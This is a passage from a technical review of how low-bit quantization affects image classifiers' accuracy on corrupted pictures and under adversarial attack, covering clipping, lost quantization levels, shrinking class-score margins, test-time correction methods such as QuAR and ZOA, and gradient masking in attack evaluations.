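Cha and colleagues report that 3-bit quantization amplifies the drop 1.7 times, from 28.7 points to 48.4, with each network measured against its own clean accuracy. Quantization lowers accuracy by 27.2 points on corrupted images, 3.6 times the 7.5-point loss on clean ones. Unlike the 2-bit ResNet-18 discussed earlier, this network does worse under corruption by every measure, including the error factor, which rises from 1.48 on clean images to 1.61 on corrupted ones.

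The quantizer changes between 6 and 4 bits, which hides part of the trend. With AdaLog at every bit width, accuracy on corrupted images is 53.91 percent at 8 bits, 54.79 at 6, 47.30 at 4 and 28.35 at 3, so serious losses begin only below 6 bits. With PTQ4ViT, it falls from 54.36 percent at 8 bits to 47.69 at 6, 18.93 at 4 and 0.35 at 3.

Most of the loss comes from quantizing the activations. With AdaLog, reducing the weights from 8 to 4 bits while keeping 8-bit activations leaves accuracy on corrupted images practically unchanged, at 54.12 percent. Reducing the activations to 4 bits as well lowers it to 47.30 percent.

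### Overflow

The error that a quantizer adds to an activation h is e = Q(h) − h. Its average square has two parts:

mean of e² = s²/12 + clipping error

Rounding error depends only on the scale s, which calibration has fixed, so corruption can't change it much. Clipping error could grow without limit if corruption pushed activations far outside the range.

Cha and colleagues ran the full-precision and quantized networks on the same images and measured clipping and total error at 16 quantizers in the last four of ViT-B's twelve blocks. They also counted harmful flips, which are images that the full-precision network classifies correctly and the quantized one gets wrong. Each cell gives the value for clean images, then the value for corrupted ones.

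| Precision | Activations clipped | Size of the error (arbitrary units) | Harmful flips, share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| W8A8 | 0.011% → 0.011% | 2,404 → 2,457 | 1.08% → 3.82% |
| W6A6 | 0.045% → 0.035% | 6,773 → 6,600 | 3.50% → 11.79% |
| W4A4 | 0.900% → 0.817% | 12,384 → 11,992 | 3.18% → 11.86% |
| W3A3 | 2.717% → 2.369% | 17,436 → 17,233 | 10.18% → 29.70% |

Clipping does not increase under corruption at any precision. At 6 and 8 bits, it affects fewer than 0.1 percent of activations because the limits are far from the mean, between 5.5 and 18.6 standard deviations away at 6 bits. Corruption typically moves a channel's mean by only 0.08 standard deviations and shrinks its spread to 92 percent of the clean value.

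Clipping is more common at lower precision, where calibration allows some clipping in exchange for finer steps. For the 4-bit network, the paper reports a rate of 0.8 to 0.9 percent in one appendix and about 3 percent in another, without explaining the difference. Neither figure suggests that corruption increases clipping. The measurements don't rule out overflow in the first eight blocks, but they are strong evidence against it in the last four. They also fit the earlier finding that calibrating object detectors on degraded pictures made little consistent difference.

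### Lost levels

ViT-B represents each image patch as a list of numbers, one per channel. The quantizer uses the same scale for all channels, so if corruption shrinks the spread of values in one channel, those values cover fewer of the quantizer's fixed levels.

With a step of 0.5, for example, a quantizer rounds 0.8 to 1.0 and 1.4 to 1.5. If corruption halves both values, to 0.4 and 0.7, the quantizer rounds both to 0.5 and later layers can no longer tell them apart. In general, if a channel's standard deviation falls from σ_clean to σ_test, the channel loses

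b = log₂(σ_clean / σ_test)

bits of resolution. When the spread halves, b is 1, and a channel that used 16 levels now uses 8. A full-precision network avoids this loss because floating-point numbers have finer spacing near zero.

On corrupted images, 20.6 percent of the 21,504 channels at the 6-bit network's 16 quantizers lost at least half a bit, 4.8 percent lost at least one bit, and the worst lost 2.51 bits. Every channel that lost at least half a bit was at a quantizer without layer normalization directly before it. Layer normalization gives each patch's list of numbers a standard mean and spread, which seems to keep the channels close to the ranges the quantizer is set to cover.

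These measurements show that corruption reduces resolution, but not how much accuracy is lost as a result. Cha and colleagues prove only that a channel with fewer levels has a lower maximum amount of information it can carry about the image's class. Many channels carry far less than their maximum, and other channels may carry the same information.

To test the effect on accuracy, they corrected the activations at two groups of eight quantizers, those that follow layer normalization and those that don't. Shifting each channel's mean back towards its clean value raised accuracy from 47.68 percent to 50.21 percent when applied to the first group, and to 49.77 percent when applied to the second. Restoring the spread as well added 1.04 points for the first group and 2.72 for the second. The gain was larger for the second group, where channels had lost levels. But restoring the spread also helped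 in the first group, where hardly any channels had lost levels, so the 2.72 points cannot all come from recovered resolution.

### Smaller margins

Harmful flips increase sharply under corruption, even though the error at these quantizers changes by no more than about 3 percent. Among pictures that the full-precision network classifies correctly, the 3-bit network misclassifies 12 percent of the clean ones and 53 percent of the corrupted ones.

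An error at one quantizer passes through all the later layers before it reaches the class scores. If z is the list of scores without quantization and ẑ the list with it, then

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ Σ K_ℓ · ‖e_ℓ‖

where e_ℓ is the error at quantizer ℓ, and K_ℓ is the most by which the later layers can magnify it. The double bars measure the overall size of a list of numbers. The predicted class changes only if the errors in the scores are large enough to reverse the order of the top two. If m is the margin between those scores without quantization, the prediction is safe as long as

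√2 · ‖ẑ − z‖ < m

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the errors lower the leading score and raise its rival by equal amounts.

The full-precision network's average margin was 3.78 on clean pictures and 2.05 on corrupted ones, a fall of 46 percent. If a clean picture has a margin of 1.0 and quantization moves the top two scores 0.7 closer together, the correct class still leads by 0.3. If corruption first cuts that margin by 46 percent, to 0.54, the same error puts the wrong class ahead by 0.16.

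A simple probability model shows how this produces an excess loss. If the error in the gap between the two scores follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, quantization flips 2.3 percent of predictions with a margin of 1.0, but 14 percent of those with a margin of 0.54. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it flips almost none of the former and 1.5 percent of the latter. Finer rounding therefore makes the excess loss much smaller, as it does for ViT-B, even though the error is the same size for clean and corrupted images in each case.

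Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021) found the same connection between margins and flips in convolutional networks. In *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*, they quantized ResNets and MobileNetV2 without retraining, keeping the activations at 8 bits and reducing the weights from 8 bits to 4. Low-confidence predictions changed first, and high-confidence ones changed only when the weights became much coarser. They tested on clean CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images, so the results support the link between confidence and flips but not its role under corruption.

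Xia and colleagues also explain why many flips do little harm. Low-confidence predictions are often wrong already, and changing a wrong answer cannot lower accuracy. Corruption therefore makes more predictions vulnerable to rounding error, but more of those predictions are wrong to begin with. This may help explain why some of the convolutional networks in earlier sections had little or no excess loss.

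The evidence for smaller margins is strong but incomplete. Cha and colleagues measured errors inside the last four blocks, not errors in the class scores, and the inequality above gives only an upper limit. They estimated how much later layers magnify a disturbance, but on clean images. If corrupted images made those layers more sensitive, errors in the class scores could grow even if errors inside the network did not.

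The size of the internal error is also a poor predictor of harmful flips when comparing quantizers. The error is almost twice as large in the 4-bit AdaLog network as in the 6-bit PTQ4ViT network, yet the two have nearly the same share of harmful flips. Errors in earlier blocks, or in directions that affect the class scores more, could explain this.

### Correcting the activations

If displaced activations cause part of the loss, moving them back should recover accuracy. QuAR does this while the network is running and leaves the weights and quantizers unchanged. For each channel it uses the mean μ_clean and standard deviation σ_clean recorded on 12,800 clean pictures, and keeps running estimates of the same statistics, μ_test and σ_test, for the pictures that arrive. Before quantizing an activation x, it replaces it with

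x̂ = (1 − λ)·x + λ·[ (x − μ_test) · σ_clean/σ_test + μ_clean ]

QuAR sets the correction strength λ to 0.5 at the 16 late quantizers. If a channel's spread has halved, this raises it from 50 to 75 percent of its clean value, so a channel that had dropped from 16 levels to 8 now uses about 12. QuAR also applies the full correction (λ = 1) to the features that enter the final classifier.

At 6 bits, QuAR raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.68 to 54.35 percent and reduced the share of channels losing at least half a bit from 20.6 to 6.9 percent. It changed accuracy on clean images by no more than 0.42 points at any precision.

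Cha and colleagues then applied the same correction in other places, without the step at the classifier:

| Where the correction acts | W3A3 | W4A4 | W6A6 | W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.35% | 47.30% | 47.68% | 54.36% |
| Before the late quantizers | 35.30% | 52.87% | 53.42% | 59.11% |
| After the late quantizers | 27.98% | 47.01% | 51.90% | 57.96% |
| At the output of each late block | 32.18% | 50.32% | 51.14% | 57.29% |

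At 3 and 4 bits, the correction improves accuracy when applied before the quantizer but slightly lowers it when applied after. The lost-levels explanation predicts this, since rescaling cannot separate values that the quantizer has already merged. But at 6 and 8 bits, correcting after the quantizer still gives about three-quarters of the gain, so most of the benefit there does not depend on which levels the quantizer selects.

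The full-precision network gained 3.8 points from QuAR, even though it has no fixed quantization levels to lose. QuAR must therefore also repair a shift in the features that harms the network at any precision. The quantized networks gained more, 6.1 to 7.6 points, which suggests an additional benefit specific to quantization. However, 1.9 of the 8-bit network's 6.1 points came from one unusual result, a rise in accuracy on low-contrast pictures from 25.80 to 53.90 percent.

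At 3 bits and without correction, the quantized network scores 27.2 points below the full-precision one on corrupted images. When both use QuAR, it still scores about 23 points lower. Displaced activations in the last four blocks therefore can't be the main reason the 3-bit network fails, unless QuAR corrects them very poorly.

Results for individual corruptions also suggest that displaced activations are not the whole explanation. At 6 bits, QuAR removed about 59 percent of the change that Gaussian noise causes in the use of quantizer levels, but accuracy rose by only 2.6 points. For elastic transformation, it removed 32 percent, and accuracy rose by 15.9 points. These percentages do not show how large each change was originally, but they show that restoring the clean pattern of levels is not enough to restore accuracy. Similarly, using the full correction at the late quantizers removed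 84 percent of the overall change, compared with 52 percent at half strength, but gave lower accuracy (53.52 percent against 54.35).

Correcting the first four blocks instead of the last four lowered 6-bit accuracy to 32.12 percent. This may be because an imperfect early correction disturbs every later layer. On clean images, a disturbance in the first four blocks changed the class scores about 4.4 times as much as one of the same size in the last four. Engineers therefore can't simply add the correction at every quantizer.

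### Other ways to adapt a running network

Other methods also adjust quantized networks as pictures arrive. They provide a further test of the explanations because they act in different places.

NEO's only change is to recentre the features entering the classifier, on the assumption that a well-trained network's clean features are centred near zero. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raises full-precision ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6 to 59.2 percent after only 64 images.

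FOA, a method from *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, adds a few adjustable inputs beside the image patches. It searches for values that make predictions more confident and bring the network's internal statistics closer to those for clean images. The search doesn't need backpropagation, which ordinary training uses to calculate how to change each weight. This is useful because rounding blocks backpropagation, and many small devices can't run it.

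ZOA adjusts the parameters of the normalization layers. Deng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, estimate the useful direction of change from two runs of the network, one with the current parameters θ and one after a small random change cε:

estimated slope = [ L(θ + cε) − L(θ) ] / c, applied along ε

Here L is a score that improves when predictions are confident and the network's internal statistics resemble those for clean images. ZOA also stores what it has learned from earlier conditions and can reuse it if similar images return.

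Cha and colleagues tested all of these on the same quantized networks. The full-precision score for NEO comes from Murphy and colleagues' own test, and the full-precision score for QuAR is the uncorrected score plus QuAR's reported gain.

| Method | W3A3 | W4A4 | W6A6 | W8A8 | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.35% | 47.30% | 47.68% | 54.36% | 55.6% |
| NEO | 31.91% | 50.29% | 51.35% | 58.09% | 59.2% |
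| FOA, two runs | 31.52% | 50.25% | 50.39% | 57.85% | – |
| ZOA, two runs | 31.45% | 50.87% | 51.37% | 58.16% | – |
| QuAR | 35.98% | 53.58% | 54.35% | 60.44% | 59.4% |

NEO gains 3.6 points at full precision and 3.0 to 3.7 points at the four lower precisions, so it seems to correct a problem that quantization neither creates nor worsens. QuAR's additional gain at 3 to 6 bits comes mainly from the corrections before the late quantizers. This is better evidence for a quantization-specific problem than QuAR's total gain.

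The ranking of the methods is less certain than it appears in the table, because the accuracy of FOA and ZOA depends on how long they run. FOA reaches 52.30 percent at 6 bits with its recommended search, which runs the network about 29 times per batch, but this is still below QuAR. ZOA's published results, however, are higher than those in the table. When Deng and colleagues let it adapt through all 15 corruptions ten times, the 6-bit network averaged 55.8 percent. In Cha and colleagues' version of that test, ZOA averaged 52.73 percent and QuAR 53.92 percent. The difference between the two ZOA results is larger than QuAR's lead, so the set-up strongly affects which method scores higher.

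ZOA also works on convolutional networks. It raised the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-50 from 18.3 to 35.0 percent by the tenth round. A much simpler step, replacing the batch-normalization averages with ones from the corrupted images, alone raised it to 31.6 percent. As with NEO, most of the gain comes from a correction that also helps full-precision networks.

QuAR's practical advantage is that it adds little time and memory. It runs the network once per batch, took about 10 percent longer than no correction on a desktop graphics card and 7 percent longer on a Jetson Orin Nano, and needed 0.17 MB of extra memory at its peak. SPA, which uses backpropagation, scored 59.14 percent at 6 bits but took more than five times as long as the uncorrected network and used 23 GB of memory. All these tests simulated low-bit arithmetic in floating point, so speeds on an integer chip could differ.

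### Training on altered pictures

Training on altered pictures might prevent some of the damage, and it works well for full-precision networks. *AugMix* (2019) blends several randomly altered copies of a picture and trains the network to give consistent predictions for the original and the blends. This lowered errors on corrupted images and also improved clean accuracy. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports ImageNet-C accuracies of 39.2 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50, 48.3 with AugMix and 58.1 with both AugMix and DeepAugment. Updating the batch-normalization averages raised these to 48.7, 56.7 and 63.3 percent, so run-time adaptation can add to the gains from better training.

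If smaller margins are the main cause of the excess loss, training that keeps margins large on corrupted images should also make a network easier to quantize. But in *CoDA*, DeepAugment helped the full-precision ResNet-50 more than the 2-bit LSQ version, whose accuracy relative to the full-precision network fell from 71 to 64 percent. The 2-bit network learned at low precision from the start, however, and may have had more trouble learning from varied images. Quantizing a finished AugMix network and an ordinary one with the same PTQ method would test the prediction more directly.

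PTQ methods can also use altered images during conversion, as the samples for deciding how to round, but this seems much less promising. *MetaAug* (2024) reports that a 2-bit ResNet-18 scored 53.71 percent with unaltered samples, 53.57 with altered contrast and 53.35 with altered brightness. In *Gradient-Based Post-Training Quantization*, Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly (2023) added noise to the internal features while using AdaRound to choose how to round, which lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 61.3 to 55.3 percent and left a vision transformer's almost unchanged. Using unfamiliar natural images as samples raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 66.0 percent but lowered the transformer's from 31.3 to 26.7.

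These accuracies on ordinary pictures show the loss or gain in good conditions, but not whether the converted networks cope better with noise or fog. The same distinction applies to *Data-Augmented Quantization-Aware Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which compares training policies, including AugMix, for low-bit networks that learn from a teacher network. The policy that gives the best quantized accuracy does not necessarily give the smallest excess loss.

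Networks trained on images with the expected corruptions keep their accuracy on those corruptions but do worse on others, according to *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021). An engineer who trains a quantized camera network on noise should therefore also test it on fog and blur.

### Other networks and weight-only quantization

Cha and colleagues measured margins, clipping and lost levels only in ViT-B, using scales that were fixed during calibration and shared by all channels of a tensor. Computing a new scale for each image would compensate if every channel shrank by the same amount, but it would not help a channel that shrank while others did not, because they would still share one scale.

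QuAR's accuracy gains extend to other networks. At 6 bits it raised DeiT-B from 43.12 to 49.09 percent and the smaller ViT-S from 32.14 to 38.35 percent. A ResNet-50 with group normalization, which rescales groups of channels within each picture, gained only 1.3 points at the standard strength, from 30.12 to 31.40 percent. Reducing λ to 0.25 raised its accuracy to 33.91 percent. These results suggest that corrupted pictures also displace activations in convolutional networks. But the results do not establish that lost levels are responsible, because NEO's gains at full precision show that such corrections can help without quantization.

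Weight-only quantization needs a different explanation because it leaves activations in floating point. Activations have no quantized range to overflow or levels to lose, so the only quantization error comes from rounding the weights.

Deng and colleagues analysed this case for a single linear layer. Suppose that the correct output for a clean input x is Wx plus some unavoidable noise, and that corruption adds an independent random disturbance δ to the input. If rounding changes the weights by ΔW, it adds an error of ΔW(x + δ) to the output. Provided that the rounding errors average zero and are independent of the pictures, the mean squared error increases by

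h · v · (V_x + V_δ), with v = a² / [3(2ⁿ − 1)²]

where h is the number of outputs, n the number of bits, and v the mean squared rounding error for weights between −a and a. V_x and V_δ are the total variances of the clean input and the disturbance.

Deng and colleagues emphasize that quantization always adds to the error under corruption, and adds more at lower precision. Both are also true for clean pictures, where the increase is h · v · V_x. Only the remaining part, h · v · V_δ, is extra error due to corruption. It grows by a factor of (15/7)², or 4.6, from 4 to 3 bits. In the *Recti-Q* tests of DeiT-S described earlier, the excess loss rose from 3.6 to 15.7 points, a factor of 4.4. The close agreement is probably partly luck, since the formula predicts squared error in one layer and the experiment measured the accuracy of a whole network.

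The formula suits noise better than other corruptions because noise adds variance. Lowering the contrast removes variance, and the change depends on the image, which breaks the assumption that δ is independent of x. Yet 4-bit weights harmed DeiT-S most on the contrast corruption. Smaller margins between class scores could explain this, since errors from rounded weights also reach those scores and can change which class ranks first.

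The harm from 4-bit weights also varies between networks. DeiT-S lost several points on each of its four worst corruptions, while ViT-B with 8-bit activations lost nothing on average across all 15 when its weights went from 8 bits to 4. ViT-B is larger, and its converter used calibration images, unlike the one in *Recti-Q*. Either difference could contribute to the contrast, and ViT-B's average could hide large losses on a few corruptions. Testing both networks with the same converter and measuring their margins and class-score errors for each corruption would help separate these explanations.

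## Natural corruption and adversarial perturbation compared

Xiao and colleagues also tested the networks in *RobustMQ* against adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to an image that makes a particular network fail. The low-bit networks scored higher than the full-precision ones. Under one standard attack, ResNet-18 scored 33.01 percent with 2-bit LSQ quantization and 13.96 percent at full precision, although the 2-bit version was less accurate on both clean and corrupted images. Xiao and colleagues conclude that quantization makes networks more robust to adversarial attack but less robust to natural corruption. These findings are compatible because the two tests measure different things. However, a network can also score well under attack because the attack works badly on it, even if it is not more robust.

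### Average change and worst change

Mean corrupted accuracy, the C defined earlier, is an average over corruptions that the designers of a benchmark choose before they know which network anyone will test. Adversarial accuracy uses the worst change within a budget ε. For a network f and images x with correct classes y,

R(ε) = average, over images, of the minimum of 1[ f(x + δ) = y ] over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

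where 1[…] is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and δ is a list of changes to the picture's colour values, none larger than ε. The attacker chooses a new δ for every image and every network.

Measuring C only requires running the network on the corrupted images. R(ε) is much harder to measure because nobody can try every possible δ. If an attack finds a harmful change, the network fails on that image, but an attack can also miss harmful changes. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on R(ε), and a poor search makes a network look more robust than it is.

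A linear classifier shows how different the average and worst cases can be. Suppose that it computes a score w·x + b from the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 picture, and that every weight has the same size a, with either sign. The overall size of the weights is then ‖w‖ = a√150,528, or about 388a. An attacker who may change each value by 0.5/255 raises those with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones, so that every change moves the score in the same direction. The total shift is

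(0.5/255) · 150,528 · a = (0.5/255) · 388 · ‖w‖ ≈ 0.76 ‖w‖

Gaussian noise at the mildest ImageNet-C level, with a standard deviation of 0.08, changes a typical value about 40 times as much as the attack does. But the changes are random and mostly cancel out, so the shift in the score has a standard deviation of only 0.08 ‖w‖. If a picture's score is 0.5 ‖w‖ from the decision boundary, the attack always changes the prediction, while the noise does so about once in five billion tries. Even at severity 5, where the standard deviation is 0.38, noise would change the prediction only about 9 percent of the time, ignoring the clipping of extreme values.

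A change to a network could also protect it from this kind of attack without helping it cope with noise. If the classifier used only a quarter of the inputs but kept the same ‖w‖, noise would shift the score as much as before, but the attack would shift it only half as much, by 0.38 ‖w‖.

They are more closely linked when the budget limits the overall length of δ instead of each value separately. If a linear classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the nearest misclassified point lies at a distance of

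d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, d is 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 picture lies about 5.5 from the original, more than 20 times as far away.

Neural networks are not linear, but *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that their nearest errors lie at roughly the distances this formula predicts. In one ImageNet example, a network gave a particular wrong label to 0.1 percent of noisy copies of an image. The formula predicted that the nearest image given that label would be 0.246 away, and a search found one 0.189 away. This suggests that a real improvement in resistance to small attacks should usually come with better accuracy on noisy images.

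### Low-bit networks under attack

*RobustMQ* used attacks of increasing strength. Most follow the gradient, which indicates how small changes to the image would affect the network's loss. FGSM takes a single step, PGD takes many smaller ones, and AutoAttack combines several methods. The worst-case score counts an image as correct only if the network withstands every attack in the set. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy at the lowest attack strength, which is 0.5/255 for the version of PGD that limits the change to each colour value.

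| Attack and quantizer | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, DoReFa | 26.61% | 19.39% | 13.57% | 13.03% | 13.96% |
| PGD, PACT | failed to train | 25.06% | 17.12% | 13.09% | |
| PGD, LSQ | 33.01% | 21.27% | 17.54% | 16.21% | |
| Worst case, DoReFa | 5.55% | 2.86% | 1.11% | 1.49% | 1.30% |
| Worst case, PACT | failed to train | 4.03% | 1.94% | 1.50% | |
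| Worst case, LSQ | 3.73% | 1.78% | 1.49% | 1.36% | |

Across the four architectures, 35 of the 36 quantized networks had a higher worst-case score than their full-precision originals. Unlike the corruption results, this finding holds whether one compares percentage points or relative drops, because the low-bit networks start with lower clean accuracy and still end with higher accuracy under attack.

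The size of the advantage depends on the measure. The 2-bit LSQ network leads by 19 points under PGD but only 2.4 points in the worst case. As a ratio, its lead is slightly larger in the worst case, at 2.9 times the full-precision score compared with 2.4 times under PGD. Both networks fail on more than 96 percent of images in the worst case, so the quantized one is hardly secure. At 8 bits, the quantized ResNet-18 has little or no advantage, and with DoReFa and PACT its PGD scores are slightly below the full-precision score.

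Xiao and colleagues also report that their ranking of architectures reverses under attack, with MobileNetV2 first, RegNetX-600M second and the ResNets last. Their own worst-case scores support this only in part:

| Network | Full precision | PACT, 4 bits | LSQ, 4 bits | PACT, 8 bits | LSQ, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.01% | 13.71% | 7.22% | 6.21% | 3.48% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.30% | 4.03% | 1.78% | 1.50% | 1.36% |
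| RegNetX-600M | 0.83% | 6.21% | 2.05% | 1.37% | 1.11% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.32% | 6.73% | 5.39% | 0.79% | 1.28% |

ResNet-50 has the highest score in every column. The order reverses at 4 bits if ResNet-18 alone represents the ResNets, but not at full precision, where MobileNetV2 is the weakest network. MobileNetV2 gains the most from 4-bit quantization relative to its starting score, but that does not make it the most robust architecture.

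### Can the attacks be trusted?

Xiao and colleagues' conclusion about natural corruption holds for raw accuracy, although much of the loss at 2 bits comes with lower clean accuracy. Their conclusion about attacks needs more support. For it to follow from the scores, four things must be true:

1. Low-bit networks classify more images correctly under the attacks.
2. The attacks find harmful changes as reliably in low-bit networks as in full-precision ones.
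3. Low precision causes the difference, rather than the extra training in QAT.
4. Results with a budget of 0.5/255 also apply to larger changes.

The scores clearly show the higher accuracy, but it is less certain that the attacks are reliable, because quantization interferes with the gradients they use. Rounding has zero slope, which QAT also has to work around, so an attack on a rounded network must estimate a useful gradient. If the estimate is poor, the attack fails even when a harmful change exists, a problem called gradient masking.

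Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, attacked the same CIFAR-10 networks in several ways. The network with 2-bit weights and activations had 83 percent accuracy under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by comparing the network's outputs for nearby inputs. Its accuracy was only 6 percent under Carlini–Wagner, a stronger gradient-based attack, and zero under SPSA, which estimates gradients differently. The full-precision network's accuracy was zero, 3 percent and zero under the same three attacks, in that order. Testing with ZOO alone would have made 2-bit quantization look like an excellent defence.

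Activation quantization explains why ZOO fails. If two nearby inputs produce activations that round to the same levels, their outputs are identical and ZOO estimates a slope of zero. If an activation crosses a boundary between levels, the output may jump and make the estimate very large. When Bernhard and colleagues quantized only the weights, ZOO reduced accuracy to zero at every bit-width from 1 to 4, just as it did at full precision.

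Masking can also occur without activation quantization. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) studied CIFAR-10 networks with 1-bit weights. When such a network assigns a probability of almost 1 to one class, the gradient can become too small to guide an attack. An ordinary PGD attack left the 1-bit ResNet-18 with 26.98 percent accuracy, compared with zero for the full-precision version. Correcting the attack for vanishing gradients reduced the 1-bit network's accuracy to zero as well, and reduced that of a VGG-16 with 1-bit weights and activations from 78.01 to 0.01 percent.

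The two studies' results for weight-only quantization differ, perhaps because Gupta and Ajanthan quantized every layer, whereas Bernhard and colleagues left the first and last at full precision. Gupta and Ajanthan also found no masking in their ImageNet networks, on which ordinary attacks succeeded completely. Those networks kept the first and last layers in floating point and added scaling factors. Masking in small CIFAR-10 networks therefore doesn't prove that *RobustMQ*'s ImageNet networks had it too.

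In *RobustMQ*, LSQ looks best under the weaker attacks but loses its advantage under stronger ones. At 2 bits on ResNet-18, it beats DoReFa by 46.85 to 37.66 percent under FGSM and by 33.01 to 26.61 percent under PGD, but its worst-case score is lower, at 3.73 against 5.55 percent. Xiao and colleagues note that LSQ is more vulnerable to AutoAttack. PGD evidently misses about as many harmful perturbations for the full-precision network as for LSQ networks. In both cases, about nine in ten of the images classified correctly under PGD are misclassified under another attack in the set.

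AutoAttack is a better test than PGD alone but may still overestimate robustness. In Gupta and Ajanthan's tests of ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights and activations, accuracy was 6.32 percent under a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes and 21.45 percent under a gradient-free method, but only 0.03 percent under the corrected attack. AutoAttack contains methods like the first two, so the 3.73 percent accuracy for the 2-bit LSQ network could be too high.

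Accuracy on noisy images provides another check. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* tested several published defences that had failed because they only made gradients vanish, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Low-bit ResNet-18 networks don't improve it either, scoring slightly below full precision at 4 bits and at least six points below at 2 bits. This is a reason to suspect that any apparent robustness they have to attacks also comes from vanishing gradients. It isn't proof, because the paper also describes a handwritten-digit network that had become more robust to small attacks without coping better with noise.

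### Eight bits on small devices

Results for 8-bit networks can depend heavily on the choice of attack. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) compares 8-bit and 32-bit networks from a benchmark for very small devices, and includes figures from an earlier evaluation by Costa and Pinto. In those figures, the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network kept its full accuracy of 87.5 percent under the ZOO attack, while the 32-bit network fell from 88.3 to 24.7 percent. Under another attack, which uses only the predicted class, the 8-bit network scored 6.5 percent and the 32-bit network 7.7 percent.

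In that second result, the changes to the pictures were larger for the 8-bit network, reaching 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for the 32-bit one. The result therefore does not show that the two networks were equally robust. Huckelberry and colleagues made a fairer comparison by limiting every change to 8/255 for both networks. Their attacks did not depend on the quantized network's own gradients. The 8-bit network scored 38.0 percent under PGD and 50.0 percent under FGSM, compared with 40.2 and 51.1 percent for the 32-bit network.

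The attack that Huckelberry and colleagues describe as specific to quantized networks lowered accuracy nearly as much at 32 bits (44.6 points) as at 8 bits (47.3 points). The large differences between the two formats come from attacks that use the network's confidence scores, such as ZOO. On a second task, deciding whether a picture contains a person, the 8-bit and 32-bit networks scored within about two points of each other under the new attacks. The 63-point advantage under ZOO therefore seems mostly due to ZOO's difficulty with rounded outputs. In *RobustMQ*, too, 8-bit ResNet-18 had little or no advantage.

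### Extra training and tiny changes

The extra training in QAT may explain some of the gains reported in *RobustMQ*, especially for ResNet-50. At 8 bits, DoReFa and PACT doubled ResNet-50's worst-case score, from 3.01 percent to 6.12 and 6.21. Rounding to 8 bits is unlikely to double robustness, so the extra training is a plausible cause. But the scores rose again at 4 bits, to 12.66 and 13.71 percent, which training alone doesn't explain unless it differed between bit-widths. For ResNet-18 with DoReFa, the whole gain appears below 6 bits. Low precision therefore seems to affect the scores, either by making the network more robust or by making the attacks less effective.

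The small budget limits the conclusion even if the gains are real. A change of 0.5/255 is half a brightness level in an 8-bit image file, which stores only whole levels, so an attacker who can alter only the file could not save this change exactly. With the medium and large budgets in *RobustMQ*, accuracy fell almost to zero for every network, so the networks cannot be ranked on those tests. The results therefore support only the claim that low-bit ImageNet networks often score higher against extremely small changes under the attacks used.

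An attacker can also use an adversarial patch, which alters one region of a picture instead of changing every pixel slightly. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) studies these patches at precisions from 32 bits down to 2. With its defence, QADT-R, the attack success rate on ImageNet rose by only 2.3 percent when the patches were of an unfamiliar kind. This is evidence about the defence, not about low precision itself. However, robustness to tiny changes spread over the whole picture is weak evidence of robustness to patches.

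### How quantization can magnify an attack

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) reached the opposite conclusion from Xiao and colleagues. They quantized only the activations of a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with many channels per layer, and trained it on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. The last two columns show results with their remedy, at the strongest setting in this comparison.

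| Activations | Clean | Under attack | Clean, with remedy | Under attack, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

Without the remedy, quantizing activations to 5 bits lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on clean images but by 9.1 points under attack. VGG-16 lost 25.3 points under attack at 5 bits.

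Lin and colleagues explain this by error amplification. Suppose that activations round to whole numbers. If an attack changes one from 2.1 to 2.3, both values round to 2 and the change disappears. If it changes another from 2.4 to 2.6, they round to 2 and 3, and a difference of 0.2 becomes 1. To see which effect was stronger, the researchers compared a clean picture's activations A with the attacked picture's activations A′ by computing

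D = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

before and after 3-bit quantization of the first convolutional layer's output. Quantization reduced D when the change to the picture was small but increased it when the budget exceeded about 3/255. The relative difference also grew from layer to layer, and more steeply at fewer bits. A change that starts out small enough for rounding to remove may therefore be large enough to cross several levels deeper in the network.

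This may explain part of the conflict with *RobustMQ*, whose budget of 0.5/255 is well below 3/255, while Lin and colleagues' budget is well above it. The threshold comes from one layer of one network, so it is not a general limit. The budget also can't be the whole explanation, because Bernhard and colleagues used FGSM on CIFAR-10 with changes of about 8/255 too, and their network with 2-bit weights and activations scored 19 percent, compared with 12 percent at full precision. They quantized weights as well as activations, and used a different architecture and quantizer.

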